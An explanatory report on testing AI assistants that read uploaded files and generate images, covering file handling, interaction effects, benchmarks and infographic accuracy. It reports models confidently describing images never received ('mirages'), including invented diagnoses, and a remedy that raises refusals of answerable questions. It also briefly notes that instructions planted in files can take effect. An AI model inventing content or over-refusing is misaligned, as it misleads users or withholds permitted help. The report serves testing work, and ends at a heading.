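# Testing AI assistants that read files and generate images: user trust and misuse

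## How an assistant that reads files and makes images works

A combined assistant is an AI assistant that accepts files and images and can generate or edit images in the same conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all do both. A user can upload a research paper and ask for a poster, or upload a holiday photograph and ask for a different sky. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

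Document reading and image generation began as separate functions, and testers have methods for each. They check document reading by comparing answers with the text, and they check image generators mainly by trying to get them to produce harmful pictures. Neither method covers cases where an assistant misreads a chart and puts the wrong figure in a polished graphic that someone forwards to a colleague, or where it uses a face from a brochure in a fake photograph. To test for these problems, testers need to know what passes from the file into the picture, and how.

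### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads a PDF of a housing charity's forty-page annual report and asks for a one-page graphic of its main findings. The report contains tables, a bar chart and a photograph of a tenant in her kitchen.

Software has to convert the file before the model sees any of this. OpenAI's API is the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the API extracts the text of a PDF, takes images of the pages, and sends both to the model. The text supplies exact words and digits, and the page images add what the text leaves out, such as the heights of the bars, the layout, and the tenant's face. Developers can choose low or high detail for page images. If they don't choose, GPT-5.6 and later models get high detail and older ones get low, so one model may be able to read small print that another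 can't with the same settings.

The model receives less of the content of other formats. The API takes only the text from a Word document or slide deck, so embedded charts and photographs never reach the model. For a spreadsheet, it takes at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. OpenAI advises converting documents with charts to PDF first. Google tells developers that Gemini similarly treats documents other than PDFs as plain text, without their charts or formatting.

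In the ChatGPT app, the result also depends on where the user puts the file. If the charity's report goes straight into the chat, ChatGPT can analyse its text and images. If the user saves it as a project file, or as background knowledge for a customised version of ChatGPT, the embedded images may be missing, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. The handling of images has also changed recently. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* stated that on every plan except Enterprise, ChatGPT would keep a document's digital text and discard the images. On those plans, the model did not receive a bar chart without printed values at all. A report on a test of file reading therefore needs to give the date, the plan and where the user put the file.

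Long files are also limited by the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. It is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text often a little shorter than a word. In mid-2026, ChatGPT Enterprise placed up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded material in the window, or about 350 pages of mixed text and images, and sent the rest of a long document only to a search index, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. The charity's forty pages fit easily. In a 600-page report, a finding near the end would reach the model only if a search retrieved it.

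The file shares the context window with the user's request, the assistant's replies and, later, the generated images. The model receives the file's text and the user's text as the same kind of input, so instructions that a third party plants in a file can take effect.

The image tool produces or edits a picture when the assistant calls it. It may be a separate model or part of the assistant's main model. According to OpenAI's guide to its image tool, the main model decides when to call the tool, rewrites the user's prompt, and passes on the new prompt with any image inputs. The API then returns the picture and the rewritten prompt.

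A tester can use that rewritten prompt to trace errors. If the report gives 41,000 households and the graphic shows 14,000, the prompt shows whether the digits were swapped during reading or during drawing. The prompt is an incomplete record, though, because the image tool can also receive images, and OpenAI does not say in the guide whether these include the page images from a PDF. A tester can find out by putting an unusual emblem in the PDF, with no text describing it, and asking for the emblem in the graphic. If the emblem in the graphic is accurate but the rewritten prompt describes it only vaguely, the image tool must have received the pixels.

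Filters check the request and the finished picture. The picture then joins the conversation, and the user may ask for a change, such as a blue headline. The system can either edit the existing picture or draw a new one, which may alter figures that the user has already checked. The model makes that choice unless the developer forces it, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*. In ChatGPT, a user can mark the area to change, but the edit may spread beyond it, according to OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*. xAI lets Grok edit any image in the conversation, including ones the user attached. A test that inspects only the first picture therefore misses a good part of what people do with these systems.

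### What each design lets through

When OpenAI brought its image generator DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT in 2023, the two were separate models. The chat model read the conversation and wrote a prompt, and DALL·E drew from that prompt alone, so anything the picture took from a file had to be put into words. The prompt could give the charity's figures as digits and its house colours as "teal and cream", but it could describe the tenant only as something like "a woman in her fifties at a kitchen table", and DALL·E would have drawn some woman who fit that description. This loss of detail gave the tenant some protection. Famous people had less, because a name in the prompt can be enough to produce a likeness, and OpenAI used technical measures to stop DALL·E from depicting them.

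In March 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with native image generation, in which the model that reads the conversation also generates the image. *OpenAI’s GPT-4o Can Now Generate Images* (McKay) explains that users can now work with one model in one conversation, without switching. DALL·E is a diffusion model, which starts from visual noise and refines it into a picture. GPT-4o's generator is autoregressive, which means it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, including any uploaded images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the launch, describes the generator as embedded deep in the model's architecture and able to use all of the model's knowledge.

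This design can carry the tenant's face itself into the generated picture. In the addendum, OpenAI lists the transformation of input images among the new capabilities that bring new risks, and gives the example of photographs altered in ways that harm the people in them. The same capability also has good uses. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) presents uploaded images as material to transform or as visual inspiration. In one example, which still appears in the Filipino edition of the post, OpenAI's *Pagpapakilala ng 4o Image Generation* (2025), the model designs a vehicle with triangular wheels from a set of reference pictures. The result is captioned "Best of ~16", meaning OpenAI picked it from about sixteen attempts. It is good evidence that visual detail can carry over from an upload to the output, but a test of how reliably this happens has to count every attempt.

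The word "native" also makes the system sound more seamless than the one OpenAI describes. Even in the 2025 launch version, the chat model reached the image generator through a tool call, and some of the filters acted after that call. In the current API, a developer names one model for the conversation, such as GPT-6 Astra, and another for the picture, such as GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. The picture model receives a written prompt, as DALL·E did, but it can also receive images. Testers can't infer much from the label on the architecture, so it is safer to find out by experiment what passes from the file to the picture.

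Live web search became a further source of content in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 reasons and searches the web before it starts drawing, so a short prompt can produce a researched picture. TechRadar's *'Not just generating images. It’s thinking'* reports that the mode can also use uploaded files. The charity's graphic might now include a national homelessness figure that appears nowhere in the charity's report. The figure may well be right, so a tester needs to check separately whether it is true and whether it is in the file, and to consider the web as a possible source. Because web pages change, the same test can also give a different answer next month unless the tester saves the search results.

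OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports that the newer model makes infographics with better accuracy and layout. It gives no accuracy rate, however, and its published test results concern harmful images. Outside testers still have to measure how often a graphic misstates its source.

### The people involved, and some terms

Four people have a stake in the charity's graphic. The user may act on a wrong number, or may be trying to misuse the assistant. Whoever wrote the PDF may find the charity's work misrepresented under its own logo, or may have planted instructions in the file to mislead anyone who uploads it. The person depicted, here the tenant, never took part in the conversation and can suffer most from the graphic. The person who later receives the image, perhaps a donor or a journalist, usually sees neither the PDF nor the chat and has little to check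 the picture against, but can pass it on to thousands of others with a false caption. A test that covers only the user's screen leaves out the person depicted and the person who later receives the image.

Trust is a user's belief that an output is correct or that a system is dependable. Reliance is acting on an output. Either can occur without the other. For example, a user may tell a researcher that AI graphics are unreliable and then send one to the board because there is no time to make another. Acting on a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe what users do to measure reliance.

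The misuse surface of a system is every route by which a user or a third party can get harmful results from it. The main route in a text-only chatbot is the message box. An assistant that reads files and makes images can also be misused through the text and page images of PDFs, uploaded photographs, web pages it searches, and every picture already in the conversation.

Tests of misuse often report two rates that are easy to confuse. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial test cases (those built to provoke a failure) that produce the unwanted result. Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches. In its test of Images 2.0 in the standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts. A grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, judged that 685 broke the rules. The filters caught 658 of those, a recall of 96.1 percent.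 The other 27 would have reached the user, for an attack success rate of 27 in 3,112, or 0.9 percent. A model that seldom draws anything harmful can have a low attack success rate even with a mediocre filter, so one rate can't be inferred from the other.

### Separating the combination from its parts

A combined assistant may fail often because it reads files badly or draws badly, rather than because it combines the two functions. To tell these causes apart, a tester runs the same tasks under four conditions: with neither function, with file reading only, with image generation only, and with both. For the charity's report, a failure could be any output that misstates a figure. The rates below are invented.

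| Condition | What the user supplies | What comes back | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The report's text, pasted into the message | A written plan for the graphic | 2% |
| File reading only | The PDF | A written plan for the graphic | 6% |
| Image generation only | The report's text, pasted into the message | A picture | 5% |
| Both | The PDF | A picture | 15% |

File reading on its own adds 4 percentage points to the base rate of 2, and image generation on its own adds 3. If the two effects merely added up, the full system would fail 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 percent of the time. It fails 15 percent of the time. The excess is the interaction, the part that belongs to the combination:

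15 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 6 percentage points.

The 2 goes back in because both single-function rates already contain it, and subtracting them removes it twice.

Whether the same four numbers show an interaction depends on the scale. As ratios, they show none, because file reading triples the failure rate, image generation multiplies it by 2.5, and 2 × 3 × 2.5 is 15. Percentage points are usually better for deciding whether to release a product, because they count the extra failures that people will encounter. They also fit a simple model in which each function adds its own independent cause of failure. Under that model, the combined rate would be about 8.9 percent, close to the 9 percent that addition predicts and well below 15 percent. Either way, the tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

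An interaction is also harder to estimate precisely than a single rate, because it combines the sampling error of all four rates. With 200 separate cases in each condition, the 95 percent margin of error on those 6 points is about 7 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 1,000 cases in each, the margin falls to about 3 points. Running the same tasks in every condition usually narrows it further.

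The grader can also distort the result. Suppose it catches every wrong figure in a written plan but misses a third of those in pictures. The 15 becomes 10, the 5 becomes 3.3, and the measured interaction drops from 6 points to 2.7, although the assistant has not changed. The comparison also has to leave out charts without printed values, the material for which page images matter most, because they cannot be put into a message as text.

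In OpenAI's API, the image tool is an optional part of each request, so it is easy to switch on and off. But the assistant doesn't always use the tool when it is on. When OpenAI compared GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 for bias, some prompts never triggered a call to DALL·E, and OpenAI had to rescale its percentages to account for the missing images. A developer can force the call, which produces an image to grade in more of the runs. But this removes a safeguard, because in ordinary use the chat model may decline to call the tool when a request looks harmful. That hardly matters when testing for misstated figures, but when testing for misuse, testers should run the set with and without forcing the call and report the two rates separately.

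## Checking that the assistant has read the file

An assistant can give a fluent and even correct answer about a file it never received. Suppose the housing charity's annual report fails to upload, no error message appears, and the user asks how many households the charity helped. The assistant may give a number and describe the chart that supposedly shows it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) named this failure a "mirage", a confident description of an image or file that the model never received. In an ordinary hallucination, the model gets a detail wrong about an input it did receive, such as the height of one bar in a real chart.

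To check that the assistant has read a file, a tester has to change the file and see whether the answer changes. Reading the answer closely does not help much, because a description of a missing image looks like a description of a real one.

### Four versions of one question

The basic test puts the same question to the assistant under four conditions, each in a new conversation.

| Condition | Example | Correct response | Failure |
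|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | The charity's report | The figure in the report | A wrong figure, or a refusal |
| No file | Nothing attached | A statement that no file arrived | A mirage |
| Wrong file | Another charity's report | A statement that this is a different report | A figure presented as the first charity's |
| Unreadable file | Blank pages, or a badly blurred scan | A statement that the text is unreadable | An invented figure |

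The test needs a condition with the right file attached, because an assistant that refused every question would pass the other three. The question should also name the charity and the year. "How many households did the charity help?" could be asked about any housing charity's report, so with the wrong file attached, nobody could tell whether an answer was a failure.

The wording must stay the same throughout, and the no-file version should not mention that the file is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three image benchmarks without the images. When they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. Testers often use prompts that ask for a guess to find questions a model can answer without the image, but this method misses some of those questions.

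The assistant can also get correct answers from sources other than the file, such as web search, saved memories, or training data that included the published report. The tester can turn off search and memory, and can check for reliance on training data by changing a figure in the test copy. If the published report gives 41,000 households and the test copy gives 43,700, an assistant that answers 41,000 did not get the number from the file.

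Two measures summarise the comparison between the right file and no file. The mirage rate is the share of no-file responses that neither mention the missing file nor express doubt. The mirage score is accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it.

Suppose a tester has 200 questions about charts, each with four possible answers. With no chart attached, the assistant says the chart is missing 70 times and answers confidently 130 times, so the mirage rate is 130 ÷ 200, or 65 percent. It gets 160 questions right with the charts (80 percent) and 72 right without them (36 percent), so the mirage score is 36 ÷ 80, or 45 percent. Part of that score is due to luck, because random guessing would get about 50 of the 200 right and produce a score of 31 percent.

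If the same questions asked for exact figures and gave no options, nearly all of the 130 confident answers would be wrong. The mirage score would fall towards zero while the mirage rate stayed at 65 percent. The mirage rate therefore shows how often the assistant would mislead someone whose upload had failed. The mirage score depends at least as much on the questions as on the assistant, and a high score is a reason to write new questions.

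### How often models describe images that aren't there

To measure the mirage rate, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that do not exist. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, satellite views, licence plates and handwriting. They sent the questions through the companies' APIs with no image and no further instructions, and GPT-5 graded the responses. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. With only ten questions per category, a single model's rate in one category could easily be off by 30 percentage points, but the overall rate is much more reliable.

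The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd and read the number on a Texas licence plate. When the researchers asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Testers can check for invented details by repeating a question several times with no file attached, since details that change from run to run can't have come from a file. Consistent details prove less, because a model may invent the same typical image each time.

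Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them and included heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore be told that it was cancer. However, the prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so this experiment is better evidence of what medical mirages contain than of how often they happen.

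Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The chat apps detected missing images more often than the APIs did, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels. Software built around a model may add such a line automatically, even when the attachment is missing. Testers should therefore test the finished product as well as the model, and include uploads that fail partway.

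Most of these models have since been replaced, and newer models don't always do better. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that asked GPT-5.2 questions about charts after all the charts had been removed. When prompts had strict output rules, such as an order to output only an integer, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of declining to answer. That can only be part of the explanation, because the rate also rose under lenient rules, from 34.1 percent for GPT-5.1 to 54 percent for GPT-5.2.

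System cards for later models give only indirect evidence. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) do not include missing images, but in the health tests GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context when information might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models are given a task that needs web search while the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging, but a model that handles a broken tool well may still handle a missing file badly. Anyone relying on a current model to read documents should run the missing-file test on it.

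### When the missing file becomes a picture

In mid-2026, X user Kris Kashtanova reported that ChatGPT made strange pictures when asked to restore a photograph that nobody had attached. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, tried to reproduce this for the technology site Android Authority. ChatGPT replied that there was no photograph, even after Gangwar insisted there was one. But when Gangwar attached a plain white image, ChatGPT turned it into disturbing scenes. Gemini returned the white image unchanged, but invented pictures when nothing was attached, including one that the site decided not to publish.

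ChatGPT passed when the photograph was missing and Gemini passed when the image was blank, but each failed another condition. A tester who tried only the condition an assistant passed would have missed its failure. Gangwar made only a handful of attempts, so the results don't give a failure rate for either product.

The prompt asked for an image with no questions and no explanatory text. Gangwar suspects this helped cause the failure, which would fit OpenAI's results with strict output rules. The prompt also apologised for the photograph's "extremely strange" content, which may be why the pictures were so unpleasant. When Gangwar asked ChatGPT about one of the pictures afterwards, it replied that the scene was hallucinated and that it should have said there was nothing to recover.

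A failure to read the file is harder to catch when the assistant generates an image. A written answer can include a warning that the file was blank, but when the user asks only for a picture, the assistant has nowhere to put one. Users would notice a stranger's face in a restored family portrait, but they might not notice invented bars in a restored scan of a faded, unfamiliar chart.

To measure how often this happens, a tester can run each of the four file conditions twice, once asking for a written description and once asking for a picture. For each run, the tester should record whether the assistant warned the user, whether it called the image tool, and whether the rewritten prompt already contained the invented scene. Repeating the test without the ban on questions would show how much that instruction contributes.

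### Benchmarks that models can pass without looking

High scores on image benchmarks are weak evidence that a model reads images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without them. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

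Luck inflates some of these scores. One of the radiology benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 75 percent with the images could reach a mirage score of 67 percent by guessing without them. The results also vary by model. According to counts elsewhere in the same study, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions correctly without images, or 32 percent, against 69 percent with them. Its mirage score was therefore 47 percent, well below the average.

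The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the benchmark, it beat the leading models that could see the X-rays, as well as radiologists, whom it beat by more than 10 percent on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, so there is no reason to expect it to do well on questions from a hospital. Since a model can get the top score on this benchmark without seeing an X-ray, a high score isn't evidence that a model can read X-rays.

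Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean to repair existing benchmarks. It removes every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. In the microscopy benchmark this left 240 of the 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. Because the questions have at most five options, random guessing would get at least 20 percent, so 15.4 percent can't be a fair measure of how well GPT-5.1 interprets images. The filter also discards easy questions and lucky guesses, and leaves the questions that the models guessed wrong without the image. The researchers recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. For a test of document reading, it is simpler to write new questions about invented figures.

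### Why training produces mirages

In standard training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and pays a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to that answer shrinks. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much extra penalty a model pays for ignoring the image. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the extra penalty is

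H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when the model knows only the question, and the second is what remains once it has also seen the image. The difference is what the image adds.

Suppose the training data contain many X-rays with the question "Is there a fracture?", and nine in ten show a fracture. A model that ignores the images and always gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent has an average loss of 0.47 bits per question, where a bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A model that reads the X-rays perfectly has a loss of zero. If only half the X-rays showed a fracture, a model that ignored them and gave "yes" a probability of 50 percent would have an average loss of one bit. The easier it is to predict answers from the questions alone, the less a model can reduce its loss by using the images.

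Models do make some use of images. Across the ten kinds of material that Ahmed and colleagues used, images raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points. But standard training examples always include the right image, so training doesn't penalise a confident answer when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany such a question. People tend to collect medical images because they show something notable, which would explain the lean towards disease. This explanation fits the evidence, but it rests on an assumption about how models answer when an image is missing.

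To fix this, the researchers added the missing cases to the training data. They paired each question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of a similar kind, and an unrelated image. The model learns to decline in the last three cases. The researchers tried this on ten open models, some of them more than once, and tested each on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages on 45 to 88 percent of the blank and wrong images before the extra training, and on 3 to 18 percent afterwards.

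For one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the results averaged over four training runs were:

| Input | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated image | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of a similar kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Refusal to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The remedy almost eliminates mirages for blank images, but it is much weaker when the wrong image resembles the right one. Such mix-ups are likely in an office, where someone might attach last year's annual report instead of this year's. A wrong-file test should therefore include a near match as well as an obviously unrelated file.

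The remedy also makes models refuse more questions they could have answered. In the worst case, one training run of InternVL3-8B, the model refused to answer for 44 percent of the correct images, and its accuracy on them fell from 53 to 36 percent. People who can't retrain a model can instruct it to decline when the image doesn't support an answer. This instruction cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate to 7 percent, but the model then refused to answer for 38 percent of the correct images.

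Further experiments with the same model showed which part of the training mattered. Extra training with correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 45 to 96 percent. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77 percent. Adding blank and wrong images brought it down to 6 percent, and wrong images picked at random worked as well as carefully chosen ones. The researchers also prove that a different training step, which rewards the model for telling the right image from wrong ones, rules out a model that ignores images. But training with the exact version in the proof barely reduced mirages, so the evidence for the remedy comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

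The choice of grader affects all of these rates. Asadi and colleagues' grader saw only the response. If a user asks about an X-ray but attaches a photograph of a dog by mistake, and the assistant replies that the picture shows a dog, such a grader can count the reply as a mirage because it expresses no doubt. Phantom-0 has no wrong images, so this error doesn't affect its results. Ahmed and colleagues tried to avoid the error by giving their main grader a description of the attached image. Even so, when people checked 420 responses, they agreed with only about 60 percent of the mirages the main grader had flagged, and with 48 percent of those flagged by a grader that saw only the response. In a wrong-file test, people should check a sample of the grader's decisions.

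### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model can also receive an image and still answer as if the image were missing. When the answer is correct, this can't be detected from the output. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Their main results come from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

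The researchers first ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer without the image in very similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model objected to the missing image. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the model's activations. To stop the probes from merely recognising certain topics, they paired slightly different wordings of the same question that had produced opposite labels.

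On radiology questions, probes using the activations from one layer of the model were right 75 percent of the time for Ovis and 72 percent for Qwen, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier using only the text of the responses was right 62 and 59 percent of the time. The activations therefore carry some information that the wording does not, but the probes' advantage was smaller on other material. For Ovis on a set of expert medical questions, the probe was right 68 percent of the time and the text classifier 67 percent.

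Another kind of probe compared the activations with and without the image, and reached 97 percent for Ovis and 96 percent for Qwen on the radiology questions. These figures are less impressive than they look because the labels came from comparing responses with and without the image, so the probe had access to much the same comparison. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that reads an image properly may still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

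Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text of the question and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If they are right, removing guessable questions from the training data would reduce only the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require experiments that alter the activations. Someone testing ChatGPT or Gemini from outside can't see the activations, so probes are of little use to them, but they can still compare answers with and without the file.

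### Files that the assistant reads only in part

An assistant may pass all four conditions and still skip a page, misread a table or damage a document while editing it. These failures need separate tests. The studies above withheld or replaced whole images, so their mirage rates can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

To find skipped pages, a tester can put one invented fact on each page of the charity's report and ask about all forty in separate conversations. If the errors are scattered, the assistant probably reads unreliably in general. If it misses the same pages every time, the software may have dropped them before the file reached the model. Some facts should appear only in charts or photographs, because some upload routes discard images. If a document is long enough that the assistant relies on search, the tester should ask each question once in the document's words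 and once in different words. A search may find "evictions prevented" when the user uses that phrase, but miss it when the user asks how many families kept their homes.

The set should also include questions about things the report doesn't mention. An assistant that skipped a page may wrongly answer that the report doesn't cover a subject. If the report covers every question in the set, the test can't show whether the assistant is right when it answers that something is absent.

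Every cell in a test table should hold a different number, so that testers can tell which cell a wrong answer came from. If the assistant gives Leeds's figure for Hull, and Leeds is the row above, it has read the wrong row. Testers should ask separate questions about tables that continue onto a second page and headings that cover several columns. In a spreadsheet, some of the answers should lie beyond the row limit described earlier.

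A scan contains only pictures of pages unless someone has added a text layer, so the model may have no extracted text to use. Testers can print and scan the same page at several resolutions and compare the answers with those from the original PDF. As the scan gets worse, a good assistant should decline more often instead of making up digits. Ahmed and colleagues saw some of this when they blurred correct images. After their full training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 29 percent of the clear images and 63 percent of the most blurred ones. Testers should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because a low error rate on bad scans might only mean that the assistant refuses most of them.

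Editing can damage parts of a document that the user never asked to change. A tester can check for this by asking for one small change, such as a new name for the charity's director, and having the assistant return the whole report. A program can then compare the two versions and list every other difference, including altered figures and missing sentences. One edit may not reveal the problem. If each edit damages 0.5 percent of the sentences that are still intact, and later edits repair nothing, about 90 percent will be intact after 20 edits. The tester can also ask for a change and then its reversal, for example sorting a table by region and then restoring the original order. The result should match the original exactly. The tester should also check the sorted version, because it could contain errors even if the final version matches.

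## Checking that a generated picture matches the file

An assistant can read every figure in a housing charity's report correctly and still put Hull's figure on the bar for Leeds when it draws a chart. The mistake is easy to miss when the text is sharp and the layout is neat. A tester has to compare the picture with the file one fact at a time to find it.

### Turning the file into questions

Before the assistant draws anything, the tester lists the facts the picture must show and the page each one comes from. A list written afterwards tends to cover only what the picture contains. The tester then turns each fact into a yes/no question that someone can answer by looking at the picture. The facts below come from an invented test copy of the report.

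| Fact in the file | Question about the picture | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The charity helped 43,700 households (page 3) | Does the picture give 43,700 as the number of households helped? | A wrong or missing number |
| The table covers five cities (page 12) | Does the chart show exactly five cities? | A missing or invented item |
| Hull's figure is 3,100 (page 12) | Is 3,100 the label on Hull's bar? | A right number in the wrong place |
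| Leeds's figure is 6,200 (page 12) | Is the bar for Leeds about twice as tall as Hull's? | A bar of the wrong size |

If the answer is unclear or the text is illegible, it counts as a "no".

Checking the picture against a list of facts from the file catches wrong and missing facts, but not added ones. To catch those, testers write down every number, name and claim in the picture and look for each in the file. They should count figures from a web search separately.

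The test needs two scores: the share of questions with the right answer and the share of pictures with no errors. Suppose 100 pictures with ten questions each contain 50 errors. Accuracy by question is 95 percent wherever the errors occur. But if each error is in a different picture, only half the pictures are fit to send out, while if all the errors are in five pictures, 95 percent are.

### Results from IGenBench

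*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten image models. The researchers collected 42,315 published infographics and selected 600, covering 30 types of chart and layout. A model extracted a description of each design and the data behind it, and people corrected the extractions. The image models then had to make an infographic from each description and its data.

The researchers wrote 5,259 questions, or about 8.8 per picture. The ten question types cover titles, chart type, decorations, annotations, axes, legends, the bars or other marks that represent data, completeness, order, and whether sizes and positions match the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the grader.

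Google's Nano Banana Pro did best, getting 90 percent of the questions right, but only 49 percent of its infographics were right on every question. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 got more questions right than OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 (61 percent versus 55 percent), but fewer of its infographics were right on every question (6 percent versus 12 percent).

The models did worst on completeness. On average, they passed 21 percent of the questions about whether the picture showed all the data and added nothing, compared with 66 percent of those about decorations. Even Nano Banana Pro passed only 84 percent of the completeness questions. When a prompt listed 15 websites for a bubble chart, it drew 16 bubbles. Scores also fell as the amount of data in the prompt grew, so a test report should state how many facts each picture had to show.

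The grader's average scores for groups of 25 examples correlated at 0.90 with people's scores, where 1 is perfect. None of the eleven other models that Tang and colleagues tried as graders reached 0.8. But mistakes on individual questions can cancel out in an average. On individual questions about whether sizes and positions matched the data, the grader and the people disagreed 12 percent of the time, mostly because the grader had missed an error. They disagreed on only 2.5 percent of the completeness questions. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions on bar heights and bubble sizes. It also helps to include some questions whose correct answer is "no", and a few blank pictures, because a grader can produce mirages too.

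Gemini, a Google model, was grading other Google models and might have favoured them. The researchers repeated the grading for 30 infographics with models from OpenAI and Zhipu AI. Nano Banana Pro still ranked first, and both new graders gave it slightly higher scores than Gemini had.

Image models may also have seen the published infographics in training. On 100 infographics published later, GPT-Image-1.5's accuracy by question fell from 52 to 29 percent, while most of the other models scored about the same as before. Testers can avoid this problem by using invented figures.

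### How small error rates add up

If errors were independent and each question had a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting all 8.8 right would be about 40 percent (0.90^8.8). The observed 49 percent suggests that errors cluster, so some pictures have several and more pictures than expected have none.

The clustering is probably weak. Tang and colleagues found that a picture's scores on different types of question were only weakly correlated, with no correlation above 0.21 and most below 0.10. But weak correlations are enough to explain the gap. In a simple model where some pictures are harder than others, an average correlation of about 0.07 between questions raises the share of fully correct pictures from 40 to about 49 percent.

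If errors are independent, a model would need to get 98.8 percent of the questions right for 90 percent of its pictures to be wholly correct. A picture with more facts needs an even higher rate, so whole-picture scores from tests with different numbers of questions aren't comparable.

The IGenBench models received their data as text in the prompt, whereas a combined assistant must first extract it from the file. Suppose a graphic needs 12 numbers from the charity's report and the assistant reads each one correctly 98 percent of the time, a rate chosen only for illustration. If the errors are independent, it reads all 12 correctly about 78 percent of the time (0.98¹²). If it then draws as well as Nano Banana Pro did in IGenBench, about 38 percent of the graphics will be wholly correct (0.78 × 0.49).

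This calculation also assumes that reading errors are independent of drawing errors. A crowded table may be hard both to read and to draw. The two kinds of error would then often occur in the same pictures, and the share of correct graphics could be as high as 49 percent. If they never occurred together, the share would be 27 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often the assistant reads each number correctly. *ChartGalaxy++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models 1,266 questions about 1,000 infographics. GPT-6 Astra got 95.9 percent right, Gemini 3.8 Flash 90.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 81.4 percent. The questions were harder than reading a printed number, because models had to match labels with values or combine several parts of a chart. But GPT-6 Astra wrote most of the questions, which may have helped it. If an assistant read each of the 12 numbers correctly 95.9 percent of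 the time, it would get all 12 right only 61 percent of the time, and about 30 percent of the graphics would be wholly correct.

A tester can measure these rates with the file-reading and image-generation conditions described earlier. If the errors are independent, the expected share of correct pictures from the full system is the share of written plans with every fact right multiplied by the share of correct pictures drawn from pasted text. A worse result points to an interaction between reading and drawing. For example, the assistant may have read a figure correctly but left it out of the prompt for the image tool.

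### Newer image models

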